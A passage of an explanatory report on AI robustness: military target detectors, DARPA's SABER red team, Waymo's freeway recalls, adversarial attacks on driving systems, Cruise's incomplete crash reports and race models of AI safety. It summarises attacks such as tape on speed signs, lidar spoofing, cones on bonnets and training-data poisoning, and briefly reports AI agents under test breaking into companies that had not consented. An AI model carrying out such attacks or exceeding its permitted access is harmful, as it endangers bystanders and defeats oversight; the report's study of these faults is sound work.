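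Maurin's strongest evidence of deception on the ground is a case in which people were deceived. In January 2025, he made a fake radio call from a command post near Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two men coming out of a bunker to search the trench, along with a third, unarmed person. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they already held the position.

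Maurin recommends aiming deception at automated systems too, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects that a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy would learn to recognise it. He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and would benefit if armies took his advice, which makes his admission that the effect is unproven more credible.

### A detector that was confidently wrong

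One of the clearest measured failures of a military recognition system happened in a test, with no enemy trying to fool it. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a surface-to-surface missile. It worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

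The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed in this test, and the published account doesn't show how much each change contributed. People still often cite the test as showing the effect of a new viewing angle.

The misplaced confidence, which worried Simpson more than the low accuracy, is particularly dangerous when a human has to approve an attack. If a detector is well calibrated, the labels it assigns with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. An officer might reasonably approve targets on that basis, but with this program the officer would have been wrong about three times in four. Raising the confidence threshold for reporting a target doesn't help much if the wrong labels also have high confidence scores.

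Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy aviator, said a system becomes brittle when too much of its training data comes from one vantage point. Driverless-car developers can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but the US military can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, but image generators are also weakest on things few people have photographed, as Stein and colleagues' trouble with multi-spectral covers shows.

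### SABER

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to find out how easily an enemy could exploit such faults. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in much tidier conditions than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA says the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

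SABER is setting up a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the US could deploy within one to three years. The attacks include physical patterns that hide an object from a detector, corrupted training data, theft of the model, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with repeated exercises in realistic conditions, so that the red team can improve its methods between rounds. These exercises are much closer to an adaptive attack than to a single test against known attacks. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, particularly wants to know what happens when an enemy combines several methods. For example, jamming a drone's radio link could force it to rely on its own camera just as it approaches a painted truck.

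In February 2026, DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the work, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) notes that more contracts may follow. The published material describes what SABER will test but doesn't report how well any system withstood attack. If BAE's work takes the full 24 months, it will end in early 2028. DARPA may also have good reason to keep detailed results secret, because an enemy could learn from them how to defeat American weapons.

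### Secrecy about an enemy's flaws

Armies have an even stronger reason to keep quiet about flaws in the other side's systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An enemy's AI weapons have flaws that someone can trigger on purpose.
2. The enemy will try to repair a flaw once it learns of it.
3. A flaw is therefore most useful while the enemy is unaware of it.
4. Each side should look for the other's flaws, tell nobody and exploit them when it matters most.

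The argument for sometimes telling the enemy adds three more steps:

5. Some flaws can also make a weapon attack the wrong people by accident.
6. The expected harm from such an accident can be greater than the military value of the secret.
7. In those cases, a side that knows about a flaw should want the enemy to repair it.

Laboratory tests are strong evidence that exploitable flaws exist, but nobody knows how much they matter in battle, which is partly why SABER exists. The claim about repairs is weaker than it looks, because in Go, retrained attackers kept beating repaired programs with little effort. If drone detectors behave similarly, a side that reveals one flaw loses little, since others are easy to find, but it also does little to make the enemy's weapon safe.

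Anyone can see the paint once the trucks are on the road, but whether it works remains secret. Brave1's spokesman said Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to Russian camouflage and would not discuss specifics. Ukraine's silence is not evidence either way, because it would have reason to stay quiet in both cases. Admitting that the stripes defeated its detectors would encourage Russia to paint more trucks, while saying that they did nothing would encourage Russia to try something better.

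The argument for disclosing a flaw depends on the kind of mistake it causes. Ukraine has no reason to want Russian drones to get better at finding Ukrainian trucks. But both sides should want each other's drones to avoid buses and ambulances. The roads where Hornets look for targets carry civilian traffic as well as military trucks.

Even a low rate of false alarms can matter on such a road. Suppose 10,000 civilian vehicles and 100 military trucks pass, and a detector flags 100 of the civilian vehicles (1%) and 90 of the trucks (90%). If retraining on striped trucks raises those rates to 2% and 95%, the detector flags five more trucks and 100 more civilian vehicles. These numbers are invented, but the risk is realistic. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian group Project Ploughshares, warned in the France 24 article that aggressive retraining on a pattern could make a drone flag a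 similar logo on a civilian vehicle.

An enemy could also cause such mistakes deliberately. Starck and colleagues imagine an army that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so that a rival's AI learns to associate the stars with a target. When war begins, the army removes the stars from its own vehicles and paints them on civilian ones. This possibility makes it harder to share information about flaws. A warning that a drone mistakes ambulances for trucks might be sincere or an attempt to corrupt the drone's training. The side that receives the warning would have to reproduce the fault before trusting it.

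### *Technology Roulette* and its critics

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made a broader argument for cooperation with opponents in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepts that the US has good reasons to seek better weapons than its opponents, but denies that they necessarily make it safer. He expects complex, opaque systems to cause accidents and to interact in unplanned ways. Deterrence can discourage an enemy from attacking on purpose, but it cannot prevent accidents.

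Danzig adds that new weapons spread quickly to other countries, some of which will spend less on safety than the US. When the US develops a weapon, it therefore indirectly increases the chance of accidents in systems it doesn't control, and it may suffer the consequences. He recommends planning for failures, designing systems that recover from them, and working with opponents on shared controls, agreed reporting systems and treaties. Reporting systems would let opponents warn each other about a dangerous failure without revealing every weakness they know.

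Danzig also says that keeping a human in the loop gives little protection, and less as technology advances. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) explains his reasoning with an Air France crash in which the autopilot switched off and the crew did not understand what to do. Military operators are often newly trained, or change jobs too often to become experts. His example of compounding failures is the outbreak of the First World War, when leaders lost control of a complicated system they only partly understood.

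Starck and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about human control, arguing that a human must remain in the loop whenever an army uses AI. The drones in Ukraine suggest that each side is partly right. Human approval can prevent some mistakes that kill civilians, because a person checking a flagged vehicle can notice that it is a school bus. It helps much less with trucks the AI never flags. It also depends on the operator having enough time and a clear picture, and not trusting a confidence score like the one in the Air Force test. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that AI will take over more of the work as drones multiply, which supports Danzig's view that human control will become less useful.

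A different objection is that talk of a military AI race is exaggerated. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, and that the spread of military AI did not meet the traditional definition of one. The paper does not reply directly to Danzig, and his argument can hold even if the paper is right, because accidents between armies require only that several of them use systems they do not fully understand, however much they spend. Race models, by contrast, depend on developers gaining something by getting ahead.

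Danzig says that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control. If he is right, an army cannot show that the danger of an enemy's flaw outweighs the advantage of exploiting it. Commanders can see the value of a truck that gets through, but they would not see an accident that a warning to the enemy had prevented.

The balance probably differs between systems. Russia and Ukraine are already fighting, so a drone that attacks the wrong truck can kill civilians but is unlikely to start a new war. The program in the Air Force test looked for surface-to-surface missiles. If a nuclear-armed state relied on a similar program during a crisis, and the program reported nonexistent missiles with 90% confidence, the state's opponent would have a strong interest in getting the fault fixed.

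## Driverless cars at road closures and under recall

A regulator can keep a company's driverless cars off a road until the company fixes them. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on any freeway in the state after its cars kept driving into lanes closed for construction. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and gives more than half a million robotaxi rides a week. On city streets, its cars seem to crash far less often than human drivers do.

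### Into closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. The following spring, its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped up in a construction zone in May and police chased it.

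Waymo said a car might fail to recognise the construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. Better cone recognition would not help a car that detects the closure but treats the other hazard as more dangerous. Waymo's June software update therefore changed both recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, and the update had reached all 3,871 freeway-capable cars by June 29.

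The repair did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Eight more occurred between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their cars.

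On November 6, Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off area on November 9, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports, so Waymo added limits over the next two days. On November 11, the California DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had recurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

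Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. Its service on city streets continues.

### The recalls

A recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, and a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix them by sending out new software. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles.

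One recall covers closed freeway lanes, a problem that still had no permanent fix on November 30, when Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. The other covers people directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on May 8 in which a car correctly stopped for a police officer, then lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic. The intersection looked clear, so the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal to stop but did not reliably keep following it once the officer was out of view. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause and finished updating its cars on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

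The closed-lane recall concerns much the same situation as the one in June. Other recalls have also followed a mixed course:

| Recall | Situation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup truck towed backwards at an angle | New software by January 2024 |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | New software by December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | New software by November 2025, but most known incidents came later |
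| May 2026 | Flooded roads | Limits on where cars drive in bad weather, with no permanent fix at first |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | New software by June 29, but more incidents from October |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, and no permanent fix by November 30 |
| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | New software by November 6 |

The school-bus fault resembles the one with the police officer in that the car stopped when it should but left too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Nothing published shows that the two faults share a cause. NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026 into whether the school-bus repair had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since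 March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Restricting where cars go can be a good temporary measure, but only if the company can tell where the danger is. Waymo can remove every freeway from its maps, but it can't list in advance every intersection where an officer might direct traffic. Flood locations are only partly predictable. In a recall filing with NHTSA (2026), Waymo said its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. All the affected cars had new weather limits and maps by April 20, yet in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

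### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. The cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the injury-crash rates as 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 185 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 at the human rate. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

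Waymo's crash data come from reports the company must file with NHTSA. The human data come from police records and mileage in the five metropolitan areas covered, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive and on what types of road. The comparison excludes freeways.

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its crash figure for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the correction for injury crashes at 32%. Some correction is clearly reasonable, and without it the reduction would still be about three quarters.

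Other differences are harder to correct. The analysis does not adjust for the time of day, and the five areas have almost no snow. Waymo's cars often drive empty between rides, with nobody inside to injure. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object to comparing new cars with expensive sensors to a human-driven fleet that includes old cars. They think the result may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. The objection is fair if the question is whether software drives better than a person in an equally good car, but it matters less to a pedestrian deciding which kind of traffic is safer.

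Waymo made the comparison itself, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Waymo opened to the public in Austin only in 2025, after the study period, so the Austin figure probably reflects relatively few miles.

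### A good average and a shared fault

The freeway incidents do not contradict any of this, because the 82% figure excludes freeways. Counting them would barely have changed it. If Waymo had included freeways and each of the 13 cars that entered a construction zone in the spring had injured someone, its total would have risen from about 185 injury crashes to 198, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

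Nobody has published how often a Waymo that reaches a road closure drives into it, which is the rate that matters to a construction worker standing behind the cones. Calculating it would require a count of the closures that Waymo's cars passed correctly, and the recall filings list only failures. Road closures are another example of the gap between average-case and worst-case performance, though nobody needs to search for the worst case here because road crews set it up every night.

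Cars that share software also share its faults, so their failures happen together, as with the AI developers that hired the same testing contractor. The 13 spring incidents took place on only three days, with five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If seven cars with the same software met a closure in exactly the same conditions, either all or none would drive in, whereas seven independent drivers who made as many mistakes on average would almost never all drive in.

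Waymo's cars have repeated each other's mistakes in ways that people probably would not. In December 2023, two of them hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart, because both wrongly predicted how it would move while a tow truck pulled it backwards. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports that neither car had a passenger. Driverless cars won't all behave identically at a closure, since they meet it at different moments and in different traffic. Human drivers also aren't fully independent, because a badly marked closure can mislead many of them.

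During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. One emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Stalling was a cautious response that would have been a nuisance from one car, but with dozens at once it became a problem for the emergency services.

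The same sharing makes repairs quick to distribute. Waymo updated its whole freeway fleet in two weeks in June, faster than anyone could retrain 3,871 human drivers. But an update can fail in some situations, and a larger fleet will meet more of them. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile has been falling.

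### Cones on bonnets and tape on signs

People have deliberately stopped driverless cars on city streets, whereas nobody set out to trick the cars on the freeways. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of cars run by Waymo and its rival Cruise. The car treated the cone as an obstruction and stopped with its hazard lights on until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against a plan to let both companies expand their paid services.

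This attack needed no knowledge of the software. Stopping is usually the safest response to something a car can't interpret, so anyone who can confuse the car can immobilise it. Making cars more cautious around cones would help on a freeway but could make them easier to stop in a city. Stopping suddenly on a freeway is also dangerous, so a rule to stop whenever in doubt would not be a simple solution.

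Researchers have tried subtler attacks in controlled tests, mostly on driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. In 2020, the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign. The same year, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University made a Tesla on Autopilot stop by flashing an image of a stop sign on a roadside billboard for less than half a second.

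Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, can be fooled in a different way. In a 2019 laboratory experiment, Yulong Cao and colleagues fired laser pulses at a lidar sensor, making it register points where there was no object. When they fed similar data to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulation, the simulated car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist. Hitting the sensor of a moving car with a laser is much harder than hitting one in a laboratory.

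A 2025 study led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, suggests that the early results do not carry over well to cars on sale. The team tried published sign attacks on several commercial cars. Some worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but most did far worse than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker has to fool the camera for the whole approach. Waymo's software lacked a reliable memory of this kind for the police officer's signal in May.

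None of these tests used a robotaxi in commercial service. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, so tape on a speed sign would probably have little effect on them. A map made in advance helps much less when a road crew closed a lane an hour ago.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is sensible after most minor collisions. But the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

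Cruise's statements to the authorities probably damaged the company more than the collision alone would have. State and federal agencies found that it had not been forthcoming, particularly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company halted operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report.

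These were small sums for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer operate in its main market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The collision probably also contributed, because it had set Cruise back by more than a year.

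When California suspended Cruise's permits, it left Waymo's in place, so Waymo kept driving while its main rival was off the road. The state later adopted stricter rules for the whole industry. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes. These rules partly implement a law passed in 2024. Cruise's conduct may have made them easier to pass, but San Francisco's firefighters had been complaining that robotaxis got in their way well before October 2023.

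Freedom Bunker notes that the rules also let the DMV impose targeted restrictions on a fleet. The DMV could keep Waymo off freeways but let it operate elsewhere. A regulator that has only drastic penalties may hesitate to use them, so the targeted option probably made it easier for the DMV to act before anyone was hurt.

Cruise's failure had no clear effect on public trust in self-driving cars. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, 68% of US drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, before the collision, and 66% said so in early 2024.

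Waymo had good reason to look more open than Cruise. After the two collisions with the towed pickup, it told the police the same day and NHTSA within four days. Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, contrasts this with Cruise's initial withholding of evidence. It is less clear that Cruise's example also made Waymo drive more cautiously, since Waymo still went ahead with freeway rides two years later and resumed them after the closures in the spring.

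### Reporting, recalls and the incentive to repair

Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. This makes faults that cause collisions harder to ignore, but does little about faults that have only caused near misses. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in the federal crash data, although Waymo's recall filing lists six there. They were missing because the cars had not hit anything, not because anyone had hidden them. IIHS also thinks the current data are too poor to monitor a much larger fleet. For *Rise of the machines*, its study of Waymo's crashes, researchers had to sort written crash descriptions by hand, which will not be practical as the number of crashes grows.

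Recall law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it, even if no one has crashed and the problem is already fixed. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a recall over crashes into gates and chains that came months after the new software. A company therefore can't patch such a fault without leaving a record. But the record can come late, as it did when the public learned of the hand-signal fault more than six months after the crash in May.

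The law also keeps a fault on record while it has no remedy. When Waymo filed its flood recall without a permanent fix, NHTSA required an amended report describing one. If a repair fails, NHTSA can open an inquiry, as it has with the school bus repair. The reporting requirement and the possibility of an inquiry give Waymo an incentive to keep working on a fault after the first patch. Elad Meged found that incentive missing when AI companies paid him for one bug at a time.

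But NHTSA's process did not prevent Waymo from returning to freeways in June on its own judgement that the repair was good enough. California's order leaves that judgement to the DMV. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that rides can take longer and cost more without freeways, which helps Uber and Lyft. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are also trying to catch up. Competition would normally give Waymo a reason to resume quickly, but under the order it must first convince the DMV.

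Stronger penalties also make it more tempting to hide a failure, as Cruise did. They work best when someone outside the company is likely to notice the failure. A news report about one car and one school bus prompted NHTSA's original investigation, and millions of people watched the video from Interstate 280. Fewer people see a car drift into an empty closed lane at three in the morning, so the regulator depends much more on the company's own logs in such cases.

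The DMV has not published a pass mark for the next repair. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. The closures would have to be different, because sending 3,000 cars past the same row of cones would mostly test the same software on the same problem.

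## Why a race can leave known faults unrepaired

Waymo must convince a regulator before it returns to California's freeways, but most AI developers decide for themselves whether to repair a fault before releasing a product. A common argument holds that competition leads them to repair too little. It has four premises:

1. Repairing a fault takes time or resources that the developer could use to get ahead.
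2. Being ahead pays.
3. Other people bear part of the harm the fault causes.
4. Buyers can't easily tell a robust system from a brittle one.

If all four hold, a developer may know about a fault, be able to repair it and still earn more by leaving it alone. Suppose a repair would delay a product by a month and cost the developer $5 million in sales. The fault would cause $20 million of harm, but only $2 million of that would fall on the developer. Skipping the repair saves the developer $3 million and costs everyone else $18 million. Society as a whole would gain more than $15 million from the repair, because some of the $5 million in lost sales would go to a rival.

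If buyers could see the repair and would pay $4 million more for the repaired product, the developer would gain $6 million from a repair that costs $5 million. The conclusion therefore depends on how far each premise holds.

### When the premises hold

Some repairs take much more work than others, and some make the system less useful. KataGo has needed years of extra training games, and Anthropic's staff found the better-behaved version of Mythos 5 less usable. A race gives developers a reason to skip repairs like these. It doesn't explain nearly as well why Anthropic left a fault in its Chrome extension that one line of code would reportedly have fixed. Nor does it explain why a fault remains when nobody knows how to repair it fully, as with agent hijacking, although a developer could still delay the release or limit what the agent can do.

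The value of a lead depends on how easily customers can switch. If they can change models in an afternoon, launching a month early may bring in little more than a month's extra sales. But the same lead could bring in years of sales if customers build their own software around the first good product.

Harm to outsiders is common in AI. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into companies that had not agreed to take part in any test. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts considered users and the general public the most exposed to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 risks. Their estimates of the chance that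 it would cause catastrophic harm within five years averaged 16.6%, a figure based on opinion rather than measured frequency.

The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe the problem of hidden quality in 1970. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they offer a price based on average quality, and owners of good cars stop selling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, because users often have to commit to a system before they know how reliable it is. In its simulated market, some bad systems score well in outside tests. Even a simple badge can reduce harmful purchases if it reliably flags the bad systems.

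Robustness is particularly hard to certify. The defence MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones, so it would have passed a certification based on the fixed set. A developer that spends a year defending against adaptive attacks may look no better to customers than one that spends a week training on a public list of attacks.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the conflict between speed and safety into a short mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these parts:

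- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A successful winner gets 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the team minds losing.

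Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and averages 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time. Its average rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so the team gains by cutting safety.

The other team has the same incentive to cut safety, and the incentive lasts until both reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point, neither can do better by changing its own level alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team averages 0.25, half of what it would get if both had stayed completely safe.

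For n teams, the general result is the safety level s at which a tiny cut in safety gains a team as much as it loses. A cut of ε raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds a risk of ε. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the result is complete safety.

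With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Two teams that mind losing half as much (e = 0.5) both choose complete safety. They also do so if capability matters twice as much (µ = 2), because they then gain less by cutting corners. A race in this model leads teams to neglect safety only when the prize, the number of rivals and the advantage from cutting corners are large enough.

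Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.2 in capability, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The weaker team can then win by choosing a level just under 0.3, and it will prefer a roughly 30% chance of success to losing, which gets it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2. The average gap between two random capabilities is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds, compared with one half when neither team knows anything about their capabilities.

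### Rivals that can respond

Each team in that model chooses once and can't react to the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is lower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

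A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. The firms can race, with both advancing at top speed forever, or they can pace, which broadly means that the leader waits for safety research and the other firm to catch up, and both then advance at the speed of safety research.

The outcome depends on the rate of disaster once the firms are ahead of safety research. In the simplest version this rate is constant, and the thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

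| Rate of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

At a rate of 0.9, for example, both firms would earn more if they both kept to the pace of safety research than if they both raced (about 0.40 in the model's units, compared with 0.34). But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses, so each needs some assurance that the other will slow down too. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because the firms then give up less by keeping to its pace.

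Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a disaster rate of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing if the delay before a rival sees new capabilities is no more than about 0.6, where 1 is the time a firm needs to gain one unit of capability at top speed. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking models before release.

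This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that information increases the danger. The results differ because teams making a single simultaneous choice can use information only to judge how many corners to cut, while firms that meet repeatedly can also make their own restraint depend on each other's.

Even then, transparency has a drawback. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and neither firm knows whether its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival finds out sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, and much more can make it possible again.

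Most faults in products such as browsers and email assistants pose little shared risk to AI companies. A hijacked assistant may harm its user and embarrass its developer, but it doesn't end every AI company's profits. Fear of a common disaster could persuade rivals to slow down together before building something very dangerous, but it gives them almost no reason to repair an email assistant.

### How large the effect could be

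*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race might speed up AI development. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

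The gap arises because a racing lab demands much more in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. (Cumulative risk here means the monthly risks added together, which can exceed 100%.) A racing lab demands a reduction of about 8.25 points:

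- 0.25 points come from discounting, as under the common rule.
- 0.5 points arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for a commercial prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan set the advantage of arriving early so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model's own contribution is the comparison with a common rule. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest's share of the difference falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

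One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Racing also makes extra safety work less effective. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by putting more into research too, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it falls to 4%.

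In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

The labs in Gan's model choose how fast to go, but the model sets how much effort they put into safety. The results are therefore little help in predicting whether a lab would repair a particular fault, except that a month of delay seems to harm a racing lab far more than it would harm an industry acting together.

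### People in a simulated race

The models assume that competitors calculate their best moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by analysing the choices of 338 online participants paired to play rival companies.

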